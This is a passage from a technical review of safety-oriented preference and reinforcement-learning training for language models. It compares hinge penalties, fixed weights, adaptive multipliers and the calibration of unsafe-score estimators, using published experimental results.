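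None of these studies compares the same threshold before and after preference training. The closest evidence comes from thresholds applied in other new settings. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold on development data so that a guard model would handle at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. When they applied the threshold to unfamiliar inputs, such as records of AI agents using tools and cases with their own written policies, the guard model handled only 34–42% of them.

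A second version of the guard model, trained with an additional calibration loss, decided 73–78%. This loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case, such as a chat, with the probability it gives the correct label on other versions of that case, such as an agent's log. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. With this loss, the threshold carried over much better, though still not exactly. Temperature scaling fitted on the development data was less effective and left an average ECE of 18.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar inputs, compared with 7.9 for the additional loss.

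Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested one of their detectors on two kinds of harmless text that were missing from its training data. The false-positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the language model. Adjusting the scores with small labelled samples, 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, reduced the rate to 4.1% or less.

The penalty weight has the same weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets its weight from a small set of prompts and warns that the result may be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send. It suggests resampling the calibration prompts as a precaution, but resampling can only show variation among the prompts already collected.

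The direct remedy is to label new responses from the current policy and reset the threshold during training. This takes more labelling as training makes unsafe responses rarer. At a harmful rate of 2.45%, finding 300 unsafe responses to measure recall means labelling about 12,000 responses. Labelling only high-scoring responses would take less work, but it would leave out the unsafe responses that the scorer misses.

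## Training experiments that change the threshold or the penalty weight

Resetting a threshold only helps if it changes the policy's behaviour, and only training runs can show whether it does. A controlled test keeps the scorer fixed and changes one setting at a time: the threshold $\tau$, the weight $\lambda$ or, with an adaptive multiplier, the safety budget $\varepsilon$. Few published experiments do this, and most of those vary the weight.

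### Penalty strength in a pairwise loss

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight penalty sizes in a pairwise loss. Their penalty is a constant $C$, ranging from 5 to 50, on every response labelled unsafe, so $C = 30$ corresponds to a hinge weight of 60 at a threshold of 0.5. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Before training, they swapped and dropped pairs as SafeDPO does. They then scored the trained models' responses to test prompts with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

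At low values of $C$, responses stayed helpful but the share of harmless responses barely rose. The best balance was at $C = 30$, where the model was slightly more harmless than one trained with SafeDPO. From 40 upwards, helpfulness fell and harmlessness did not improve.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large penalty overwhelms the helpfulness signal and makes the model avoid anything risky. But an over-cautious model should at least be more harmless. Numerical trouble seems a likelier cause, and they warn about it themselves when they explain why they swap pairs. For a pair with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, their loss gives a weight roughly proportional to

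$$e^{(1+a)(C-\beta M)}$$

where $M$ is the log-ratio margin, which is 0 at the start, and $a$ is a separate amplification setting. With $C=30$ and $a=0.2$, such a pair starts with about $2\times10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair of safe responses. Training presumably survives this only because optimisers clip or rescale large gradients.

A second sweep kept $C$ at 30 and raised $a$. Helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed once $a$ reached 0.6. This setting gives an initial weight proportional to $e^{48}$, the same as $C=40$ with $a=0.2$, where results deteriorated in the first sweep. The match suggests that performance fell in both sweeps because the updates broke down, not because the penalty became too strict.

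The best value, 30, therefore probably won't carry over to other losses. SafeDPO's logistic loss never gives a pair a weight above 1, and Kim and colleagues got good results with it using a margin of 10, which plays the same role as $C$.

No published study seems to sweep $\tau$ itself in a pairwise loss. The sweeps of $C$ and of SafeDPO's margin come closest, but both use binary labels fixed in advance, so they change how heavily an unsafe response counts but not which responses count as unsafe. A direct test would score the stored responses with a graded scorer and train at several thresholds while keeping the maximum penalty $\lambda(1-\tau)$ constant, for example with weights of 12.5, 20 and 50 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Otherwise, raising the threshold would also weaken the penalty, and the results would mix the two effects.

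### A moving weight and a larger fixed one

The remaining experiments use reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. Pandit and colleagues compared two versions of their hinge on the average cost, with the same scorer and 0.5 as the threshold between safe and unsafe. The penalty weight varied between 3 and 10 in one run and stayed at 30 in the other.

The moving weight made little difference on ordinary prompts, but on jailbreak prompts it lowered the unsafe score below 0.5 for nearly half of the unsafe responses. The fixed weight of 30 lowered the score below 0.5 for every response on both kinds of prompt, but many responses then had low helpfulness rewards, including some that were safe and potentially useful.

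Pandit and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the instability of a moving weight. But the weights also differed in size, since one run used 30 and the other never went above 10. A run fixed at 10 would have helped to separate the two explanations. Their main model, trained with a fixed weight of 20, gave safe responses to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, according to the cost model. This result falls between those of the other two runs, and the size of the weight alone could explain that order.

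The threshold in the main runs is also unclear. The list of training settings gives it as "−0.4, −0.5", although the scorer's output lies between 0 and 1. An average of such scores can't be negative, so a hinge at either value would always be active and the penalty would be linear. The values may instead apply to the score before the sigmoid, which would make them equivalent to thresholds of about 0.40 and 0.38 on the final score.

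### Setting a budget instead of a weight

With an adaptive multiplier, the developer chooses an acceptable rate of harm and training adjusts the penalty weight to reach it. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which here sampled four responses to each prompt and made the above-average ones more likely.

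Training ran for 80 steps on 120 harmful prompts and 200 benign prompts that look risky. Han chose harmful prompts that the original model answered harmfully on some attempts but not others, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a group are equally good.

The scorer was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. On a harmful prompt, the basic reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the response gives real help with the harmful request. The multiplier subtracts a further $\lambda p$. This penalty has no threshold, so it is linear and not a hinge. After every step the multiplier changes by

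$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.5\,(\bar{p} - \varepsilon)$$

and stays between 0 and 10. Here $\bar{p}$ is a running average of $p$ on the harmful training prompts. If it is 0.30 and the budget is 0.10, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per step. A second multiplier limits refusals of benign prompts in the same way, with a budget of 0.10 throughout.

Han then tested each model on 1,037 new adversarial prompts from four benchmarks. Many of the prompts put the harmful request in the image. A language model that played no part in the reward judged the responses. Each row of the table shows one training run.

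| Setting | Harmful responses | Benign prompts refused | Harm multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 3% | – |
| No budget | 12.2% | 4% | 0 |
| Budget 0.20 | 12.0% | 2% | 0 |
| Budget 0.10 | 7.6% | 3% | 1.42 |
| Budget 0.05 | 6.5% | 3% | 3.78 |
| Fixed weight 2 | 8.1% | 5% | 2 |
| Fixed weight 1.42 | 12.0% | 4% | 1.42 |

Harm fell with each tighter budget on all four benchmarks. Over-refusal did not clearly increase, but the test used only 100 benign prompts, so each percentage point is a single prompt. Under the loosest budget, the multiplier peaked at 0.98 and returned to zero by step 53, so the run ended much like the one without a budget. Under the tightest budget, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped, and the harm rate was still above 5%.

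The harm rates depend on the judge. A second judge, which had access to the images, gave rates of 19.7%, 15.0% and 13.7% for the three budgets. The order is the same under both judges, but a budget of 0.10 doesn't guarantee a harm rate below 10%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it varies between training runs. Han trained with and without the 0.10 budget using three random seeds. Harm fell from 12.2% to 7.6% with one seed and from 10.8% to 5.1% with another, but only from 10.0% to 9.8% with the third. The average reduction is 3.5 points, and Han gives a 95% interval of 2.5 to 4.6, which covers only variation between test prompts. Treating the three reductions as the sample gives an interval from about −4 to 11 points, so three runs alone can't rule out that the budget has no effect. Han points out that the seed with almost no gain also had the lowest early harm estimates, and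 therefore the lowest average multiplier. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three runs.

The multiplier in Han's design also works differently from the weight in $r-\lambda h$. Responses to harmful prompts get no helpfulness reward, so raising the multiplier doesn't change which of two responses has the higher total. It only makes the updates on harmful prompts larger relative to everything else. The budget still had an effect when Han tripled the learning rate, which suggests that larger updates don't fully explain that effect.

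Under the 0.10 budget, the multiplier rose to about 2 and then settled at 1.42. In the fixed-weight runs, holding the weight at the peak value matched the budget's result, but holding it at the final value gave almost no improvement over having no budget. Han concludes that a developer can only find the right weight by watching the multiplier's whole path.

This conclusion needs more runs to support it. The basic reward already penalises harm with a weight of 1, so the two settings have total weights of 3 and 2.42. Raising the total weight from 1 to 2.42 lowered harm by 0.2 points, and raising it from 2.42 to 3 lowered harm by another 3.9. Such a sudden jump is possible, but Han reports only one run for each fixed weight, and the difference between seeds was larger than the jump.

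### When normalisation cancels the weight

A developer can raise the penalty weight and see no change at all, because of a detail in standard GRPO. The method computes an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's total reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. On Han's harmful prompts the total reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p_i$. The factor $1+\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation, so it cancels.

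A hinge has nearly the same problem. Suppose four responses have equal helpfulness rewards and one exceeds the threshold by 0.4. Its advantage is −1.73 and the other three each have an advantage of 0.58, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 100. An excess of 0.01 would give the same advantages. When the helpfulness rewards differ, the weight matters because it can change which response scores best, but each further increase has less effect.

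Han shows the result in training, using an open scorer with corrected scores. Under standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm averaged 10.2% over three seeds, compared with 8.9% without a budget. Without the division by $s$, as in the budget sweep above, the multiplier took effect and harm fell from 13.1% to 6.1%. Standardising the reward and the penalty separately, then applying the weight, also reduced harm, from 8.9% to 4.8%.

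### Fixed weight or adaptive multiplier

Pandit and colleagues argue for a fixed weight. They say that an adaptive multiplier makes training unstable because it changes alongside the policy, and that its theoretical guarantee holds only on average over the run. If the policy alternates between 2% and 18% unsafe responses, the average is 10%, but a developer has to deploy one version, and averaging the parameters of all the versions isn't practical for a large model. A fixed hinge applies the same correction whenever a batch exceeds the limit, so there is no multiplier to oscillate. The exact-penalty results imply that, in theory, any sufficiently large weight will work.

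Pandit and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with the fixed hinge, using the same cost model for both. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts, people rated 57.0% of responses safe after training with Safe RLHF's cost model and the multiplier, and 67.5% when the hinge replaced the multiplier. With their own cost model, the same change raised the safe share from 71.0% to 91.5%, and the share that was both safe and helpful from 64.5% to 85.5%.

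Human raters confirmed these large gains. But the comparison again changes both the kind of weight and its strength. Safe RLHF divides its combined update by $1+\lambda$, so a higher multiplier shifts the balance towards safety without making the total update much larger. The fixed hinge has no such division, so its weight of 20 produces much larger safety updates, which may explain some of the gains.

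Han argues for an adaptive multiplier because people who deploy a model can say what rate of harm they would accept but have no natural way to choose a weight, so they have to train, evaluate and try again. If they set a harm budget instead, training determines the weight. A fixed weight that works with one scorer may also fail with another. For example, a weight of 2 gave 8.1% harm with Jev but 9.7% with the open scorer. An adaptive multiplier also falls to zero once the policy meets its budget, which Han says a constant weight cannot do.

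That last argument applies to a linear penalty but not to a hinge on the average, which is zero below the limit. For a hinge on each response, Han's case is stronger. With a KL term in the objective, every weight gives a different policy, so the weight must be chosen, either by hand or automatically.

One weakness of an adaptive multiplier is that it depends on the level of the scores, because it compares their average with the budget. With the open scorer, which greatly overstated how often the model refused benign prompts, the adaptive budgets gave 12.7% harm, compared with 9.7% for the fixed weight of 2.

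These experiments show little evidence of oscillation. Under Han's 0.10 budget, the multiplier overshot once and then came down, though 80 steps may be too few for repeated swings to appear. Pandit and colleagues accept that the right fixed weight depends on the task, and suggest adaptive but stable weights as future work. Neither has compared a fixed hinge with an adaptive multiplier at equal strength over several seeds, so it is still unclear which to choose.

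### Limits on single responses

All of Han's budgets apply to an average, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. A stricter design sets a limit $\tau$ on the unsafe score $u$ of each response, but lets a response exceed it by up to $\xi$ for a penalty of $\lambda\xi$. The smallest allowed $\xi$ is $\max(0, u-\tau)$, which gives the hinge penalty $\lambda\max(0, u-\tau)$. *Every Sample Counts* gives the classic example, the soft-margin support vector machine, a classifier that allows some training points to fall on the wrong side of its boundary but penalises them.

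Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the per-response method of Peng and colleagues, takes this approach with a cost model whose dividing line is zero. It changes the weight after each batch:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\Big(\lambda_t + \alpha\,\overline{\max(0, C)},\; \lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

The bar denotes the average over the batch, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Safe responses count as zero instead of negative, so the average is never negative and the weight can only rise. The usual theory of adaptive multipliers requires some policy to meet the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). No policy can do that here, because the average excess cannot fall below zero, so Peng and colleagues deliberately treat $\lambda$ as a growing penalty and not as a multiplier in the usual sense.

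They tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on the Llama model described earlier. The Alpaca results are below. The reward column shows the change in average helpfulness reward from the original model, and lower costs mean safer responses.

| Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
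| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

RePO and Safe RLHF had similar average costs, but the cost model rated 3.9% of RePO's responses unsafe and 9.4% of Safe RLHF's. This would be expected if a limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. RePO was also more helpful, so its stricter limit didn't simply produce more refusals. On Llama, average reward rose by 0.16 under RePO and fell by 1.20 under Safe RLHF.

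Peng and colleagues say that the comparison isolates the effect of the hinge, since it is the main difference between the two algorithms. The Alpaca comparison does not isolate it, because it used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had trained and published, so the training data and settings differed too. The Llama comparison is closer to a controlled test, but SACPO's average cost there was 4.12, which missed even the limit on the average. That result is better evidence of how well SACPO's settings suited the model than of how average limits perform in general.

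Another option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method, RAD, that does this with a dominance constraint. In its simplest form, dominance means that the policy's share of responses with costs above any threshold is no larger than a comparison distribution's. A weaker form requires only that the average hinge excess be no larger at any threshold. With either form, the developer chooses a comparison distribution instead of a single $\tau$.

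### Limits for each category of harm

Low unsafe rates for some kinds of harm can also offset a high rate for another. Suppose 95% of prompts belong to categories where the policy is unsafe 1% of the time, and the other 5% belong to a category where it is unsafe 40% of the time. The overall rate is 2.95%, which meets a budget of 3%. Raising the penalty everywhere would reduce harm in the 40% category but also cause more refusals in categories that are already safe.

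*Every Sample Counts* notes that constrained reinforcement learning already had versions with a separate limit for each category of harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea to pairwise training, using a loss with a separate safety margin for each category. Each margin grows while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and shrinks as the model improves. If the margins work like SafeDPO's, a larger one keeps the category's pairs influential for longer, so training concentrates on the kinds of harm that the model handles worst.

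Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two language models. Cat-DPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness overall. It also narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe categories, which matters more here because the separate margins are meant to do this. On XSTest, Cat-DPO scored 77.5% for compliance. If this is the share of safe prompts that the model answered, it refused more than a fifth of them, so separate margins don't prevent over-refusal.

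Finer limits also need more data, because each category's margin depends on an estimate of its own harm rate. With 50 responses in a category and a true harm rate of 10%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. A margin adjusted after every new estimate would mostly follow noise, particularly in rare categories. Averaging over more responses makes the estimate steadier, but the margin then adjusts more slowly to real changes in the policy.

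## Training experiments that change the unsafe-score estimator

The threshold and the weight determine how training uses an unsafe score, but the scorer produces that score. Pandit and colleagues tested how much the scorer matters by training four policies, one for each combination of two cost models and two objectives. The cost models were Safe RLHF's and their own. The objectives were Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier and Pandit and colleagues' fixed hinge, both applied to the average cost. People then judged one response per prompt from each policy. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on JailbreakBench, with the guard model WildGuard as judge.

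| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| New | Hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% | 93.5% |

On the paper's own prompts, changing only the objective raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3 points. Changing both raised it by 29.6 points, 12 more than the sum of the separate gains. In the human ratings on JailbreakBench, the variants rank in the same order, and changing both gained 10 points more than the sum. With 200 prompts, that extra gain has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is less certain than the order.

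The main test favours the new cost model. Pandit and colleagues took the test prompts and the cost model's training data from different parts of a dataset they had built, and both parts were labelled under the same rules. JailbreakBench is a fairer test, although 200 of the prompts in their dataset are modelled on its design.

The extra gain may also be due to a step size that was too small for the new scores. Safe RLHF changes the logarithm of its multiplier in proportion to how far the average cost is over the limit. Its own costs can exceed the limit by 5 or more, but scores between 0 and 1 can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5. At a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier would then rise by about 0.5% per step instead of 5%. Unless Pandit and colleagues rescaled the step size, the multiplier barely moved in the run that combined Safe RLHF with the new cost model, which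 would make that run look worse than it should.

The test also does not show why the new cost model is better, because the starting model, the data, the labelling rules and the loss all changed at once. Pandit and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, and trained its last six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The Safe RLHF model started from a weaker base and learned from comparisons as well as labels.

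Pandit and colleagues mainly credit their loss, because it uses only labels. But Dai and colleagues had already tried using labels alone in Safe RLHF, where they replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier. Harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. They argue that comparisons show which direction the policy should move in, while labels set the zero point. The two results conflict, and the classifier's quality may matter more than whether it was trained on comparisons.

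### How comparisons could push safe responses above zero

Pandit and colleagues support their view with a small calculation. Suppose two responses are both labelled safe, but annotators judge the second slightly more harmful. The first has a cost of $C_1=-0.9$, and training has to find the cost $C_2$ of the second. With $N$ comparisons between them and $K$ safety labels, the terms of the loss that involve $C_2$ are

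$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1) \;-\; K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The comparisons push $C_2$ up, away from $C_1$, and the labels push it down, below zero. The two balance when

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\big(1+e^{\,C_2-C_1}\big)$$

A set of $K$ responses has $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, or $N/K=2$. At this ratio the solution is $C_2\approx 0.1$, which puts a safe response on the unsafe side of zero. Larger sets have more comparisons per label, so the problem would get worse.

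This calculation doesn't describe the loss that Safe RLHF uses. It treats all ten comparisons as being between the same two responses, when only one of the ten is. More importantly, the Safe RLHF loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the label terms grow as fast as the ranking terms. Setting $N=K$ gives $C_2=C_1/2=-0.45$, which is still safe.

This holds more generally if training can set each score freely and the rankings agree with the labels. If the highest unsafe score among the safe responses is above zero, each comparison with a safer response pushes it down overall, because the ranking term pushes it up with a gradient of at most 0.5 and the label term pushes it down with a gradient of more than 0.5. Comparisons with unsafe responses only push it further down, so the score can't stay above zero.

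Comparisons still reduce the margin for error. The labels alone would keep pushing a safe response's cost down, but in the example the ranking term holds it at half the cost of its safer neighbour. A neural network also can't set each score freely, and annotators sometimes contradict themselves. Some safe responses could well score above zero for these reasons, but the loss doesn't make this inevitable.

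### Checking the gap between two cost models

Pandit and colleagues also ran both cost models on 1,000 stored responses from Safe RLHF's test data. For this test they retrained their own model on Safe RLHF's training data, so their curated examples can't explain the result.

| Cost model | Safe responses passed | Unsafe responses flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
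| New | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

Dai and colleagues report far better results for their cost models. Safety classification accuracy on test data was 95.6% in the first round of training, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The test data was much like the training data, as it was in *BeaverTails* (2023), which tested an earlier cost model of the same kind on a held-out tenth of its own dataset. But Pandit and colleagues also used Safe RLHF's test data, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain the difference.

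The model version doesn't explain the gap either. At 84.5% accuracy, even the weakest version would make about 155 errors on 1,000 similar responses, but the older model made 422, all on safe responses.

A problem with the scale or the threshold seems more likely. *Beaver's Cost Model*, PKU-Alignment's documentation for version 1.0, lists a raw cost of −10.75 for a harmless greeting, far below the dividing line of zero. PKU-Alignment reports −9.44 for the same greeting in version 2.0. $\sigma$ would map either cost to less than 0.0001. Yet Pandit and colleagues list scores from the older model on a 0-to-1 scale, where a harmless answer about passing time at an airport gets 0.586 and a polite refusal to suggest a place for a murder gets 0.985. If these scores are $\sigma$ of the raw cost, the refusal had a cost of about +4.2, which is very strange for a model trained on labels that count refusals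 as harmless.

A different conversion could produce such numbers. If raw costs from −20 to 10 were scaled linearly to the range 0 to 1, a cost of zero would become 0.67, and a safe response with a cost of −3 would get 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Another possible error is reading the score at the wrong token, since the model computes a score after every token but only the last one counts. In PKU-Alignment's example for version 2.0, the final score is −9.44, but the one before it is −2.66 and an early one is +3.64. A reversed sign is not the explanation, because the older model would then have passed the unsafe responses.

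The older model was too strict, and it was probably also worse than the new model at ranking responses to Pandit and colleagues' prompts. When they scored a Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 of these prompts, the older model passed only 94. People judged 8 of those unsafe, almost the same rate as among the 786 responses that the new model passed. If the older model had ranked responses well and was merely too strict, nearly everything it passed should have been safe, as were all 44 responses it passed in Safe RLHF's test data. Recalibrating the older model and repeating the four training runs would show how much each problem contributed.

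### Three places where a multiplier can stop

With an adaptive multiplier, a scorer that is too strict or too lenient can override the safety budget altogether. Han shows this with a short derivation. Let $h$ be the true rate of harmful responses and $\hat h$ the scorer's average on the same responses. The scorer's average error is

$$b = \hat h - h$$

The multiplier rises when $\hat h$ is above the budget $\varepsilon$, falls when $\hat h$ is below it, and must stay between zero and a cap. Once the policy stops changing, the multiplier can therefore settle in only three states.

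| Multiplier | Scorer's average $\hat h$ | True rate $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Settled between zero and the cap | Equal to $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon-b$ |
| Switched off at zero | At most $\varepsilon$ | At most $\varepsilon-b$ |
| Stuck at the cap | At least $\varepsilon$ | At least $\varepsilon-b$ |

With a budget of 10%, a scorer that overstates harm by 4 points shifts the target for the true rate to 6%, and one that understates it by 5 points shifts the target to 15%. If the scorer overstates harm by 16 points, the target is −6%, which no policy can reach, so the multiplier rises to its cap. If it understates harm by 10 points, the target is 20%, so a policy that starts at 17% already meets it and the constraint has no effect.

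The derivation doesn't depend on how well the scorer ranks responses. Han tested this by distorting the probabilities $p$ from Jev, the scorer used in the budget sweep, in ways that preserve their order. Raising $p$ to the power 0.3 inflates it (0.1 becomes 0.50), and cubing it deflates it (0.5 becomes 0.125). The distorted scores affected only the penalty and the multiplier's updates, while the basic reward used the original scores. The budget was 10% throughout. The multipliers below come from one seed, and the harm rates are averages over three.

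| Scores | Final harm multiplier | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, $p^{0.3}$ | 10 (the cap) | 7.1% |
| Original | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Deflated, $p^3$ | 0 | 12.2% |

The same state appeared in all three seeds. With the deflated scores, harm was no lower than in training without a budget. The inflated scores did no visible damage, but only because a cap of 10 happened to give a good result. With those scores the cap determines the policy, so changing the budget from 10% to 5% would presumably have made no difference.

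The distortions change more than the average score. For example, inflating the scores shrinks the gap between responses scored 0.8 and 0.9, which also affects the penalty. Distorting only the multiplier's updates would have been a cleaner test. The effect on the penalty matters little for the deflated scores, because a multiplier of zero removes the penalty whatever its shape.

### Repairing the average with labels

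Han's other scorer shows the same problem without artificial distortion. It uses probabilities from a frozen open model with 4 billion parameters, which ranks harmful responses almost as well as Jev does. But on benign prompts its average refusal probability was 0.18, when only 2% of the responses were refusals. Subtracting this overestimate of 0.16 from the refusal budget of 0.10 gives a target refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible.

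The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising. Averaging 0.08 over the budget adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step, or about 3 over 80 steps, and in one run it reached 2.8. At that rate, it would have reached its cap of 10 in about 250 steps. Because the multiplier penalised refusals that weren't happening, it also weakened the policy's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

To correct the scores, Han had a language model label responses to the training prompts, then fitted an isotonic map. This step function never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. About 200 labels for each question reduced the average error to around 0.01. Han used the corrected scores for the penalty and the multipliers, but kept the original ones in the basic reward. The map gives identical values to responses on the same step, which would remove useful differences from the basic reward. When Han also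 put an isotonic map into Jev's basic reward, harm was 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

Correcting the open scorer's scores greatly reduced harm. The harm rate averaged 8.9% over three seeds under standard GRPO with no budget, 7.6% with a budget and uncorrected scores, and 4.8% with a budget and corrected scores. The corrected version had the lowest rate in every seed. On HADES, a benchmark of attacks hidden in images, the rates were 28.9%, 23.6% and 12.8%, in the same order. HADES was not used in training or in fitting the map.

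Refusals of benign prompts did not rise much. They averaged 4.0% on the 100 held-out prompts, compared with 1.3% under standard GRPO, and stayed at 1–2% on a larger set of 400 benign prompts. Simply telling the original model to decline harmful requests gave a 5.0% harm rate, but the model refused 25% of the held-out benign prompts.

The same language model supplied the labels for the map and judged the final responses, which could have favoured the corrected version. Two checks suggest that the benefit is not just agreement with that model. Han fitted another map to labels from a different model, and it gave 6.6% harm in a variant of the training setup where the original map gave 6.1%. A human annotator's ratings of 200 responses, projected onto the full test set, gave 8.2% harm for the corrected policy and 13.6% for the uncorrected one.

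Two cruder repairs helped less than the map. In a single-seed comparison, dropping the refusal budget gave 9.0% harm and loosening it to 0.26 gave 9.5%, compared with 7.1% for the map. Both repairs also require the developer to know in advance that the refusal scores are the problem.

When Han fitted a map to Jev, harm fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, but some of the improvement probably came from a stricter target rather than better calibration. The map slightly overcorrected, giving held-out responses an average harm score of 0.25 when the judge labelled 21% of them harmful. By Han's formula, an error of +0.04 turns a 10% budget into a 6% one.

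A map also has to work for the responses the policy will produce later. The open scorer's error on refusals stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout training, but its error on harm changed as the policy improved. Early in training the scorer understated harm by 0.24, although its error over the whole run averaged only −0.02. Han therefore fitted the map to responses from a complete run without a budget, rather than only to the starting model's responses.

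Corrections can also fail on a new dataset. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) fitted a constant shift to the log-odds of its classifiers' scores on one dataset and applied it unchanged to 4,096 question–answer pairs from BeaverTails. The classifiers then classified nearly every pair as safe. If a training penalty had used scores shifted like this, the penalty would have almost disappeared.

### Keeping the corrected multiplier effective

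Correcting the scores does nothing if the training algorithm then cancels the multiplier, as standard GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the weight that a penalty actually receives:

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{s_C}{s_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $s_C$ is the standard deviation of the cost within the group, and $s_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the combined reward. On Han's harmful prompts, $s_{\text{total}}=(1+\lambda)s_C$, so the penalty's effective weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and the basic reward's is $1/(1+\lambda)$. These weights always sum to 1 and both terms discourage harm, so raising the multiplier from 2 to 10 only shifts weight from the basic reward to the penalty.

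*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* addresses this by standardising the reward and the cost separately, then multiplying the cost by $\lambda$. The weights on Han's harmful prompts then sum to $1+\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of 2 triples the total weight against harm. The 4.8% result used this method. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead did not work. Harm was 8.3% without a budget, 7.7% with uncorrected scores and 7.5% with corrected ones, differences small enough to be chance.

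When only one response in a group exceeds the hinge's threshold, separate standardisation gives it the same penalty however small the excess, as standard GRPO does. Han's alternative avoids this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation, so a larger excess gets a larger penalty. With $\lambda=10$ and a group of four, an excess of 0.4 puts the penalised response 3.0 below the group average, and an excess of 0.01 puts it 0.075 below. In Han's runs, which had no hinge, this alternative gave slightly more harm (6.1%) but moved the policy less from its starting point.

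### The effective threshold of a fixed hinge

A fixed hinge has no multiplier to run away, but a scoring error still moves its threshold. If every estimated score is $b$ too high, the penalty is

$$\lambda\max(0,\;u+b-\tau) = \lambda\max\big(0,\;u-(\tau-b)\big)$$

If the estimator's scores are too high by a constant $b$, the effective threshold is $\tau-b$. A nominal threshold of 0.5 is effectively 0.35 if scores are 0.15 too high, and 0.65 if they are 0.15 too low. With a hinge, this error changes which responses are over the threshold, so it doesn't cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average. It would cancel with a linear penalty on each response, such as Han's.

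The next table applies such errors to the earlier three-response example, with $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=10$ and $\beta=1$. The true unsafe scores are 0.05 for the refusal, 0.45 for the careful answer and 0.85 for the harmful one.

| Scoring error $b$ | Effective threshold | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | 0.85 | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| −0.15 | 0.65 | 4% | 78% | 17% |
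| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| +0.15 | 0.35 | 13% | 85% | 3% |

Underestimating the unsafe scores by 0.15 quadruples the harmful share, while overestimating them by 0.15 reduces it by only about 2 points and more than doubles the refusals. Other examples would give different figures, but the effects of each error would be in the same direction.

If the hinge applies to the average score instead, the same error moves the limit on the average to $d-b$, just as it moves Han's budget to $\varepsilon-b$. An overstated average can keep the hinge permanently active, but the hinge's weight stays fixed, whereas an adaptive multiplier would keep rising.

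Real errors usually vary with the score, so the effective threshold is the true score at which the estimate crosses $\tau$. If Jev's original scores were accurate, a hinge at 0.5 would begin at a true score of 0.10 on the inflated scores and 0.79 on the deflated ones. Changing $\tau$ alone could make the hinge start in the right place, but the size of the penalty above the threshold would still be wrong. Correcting that takes a full map from estimated to true scores. Neither Han nor Pandit and colleagues trained with different scorers under a per-response hinge, so these shifts are calculated rather than measured.

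### A dead zone for underestimated costs

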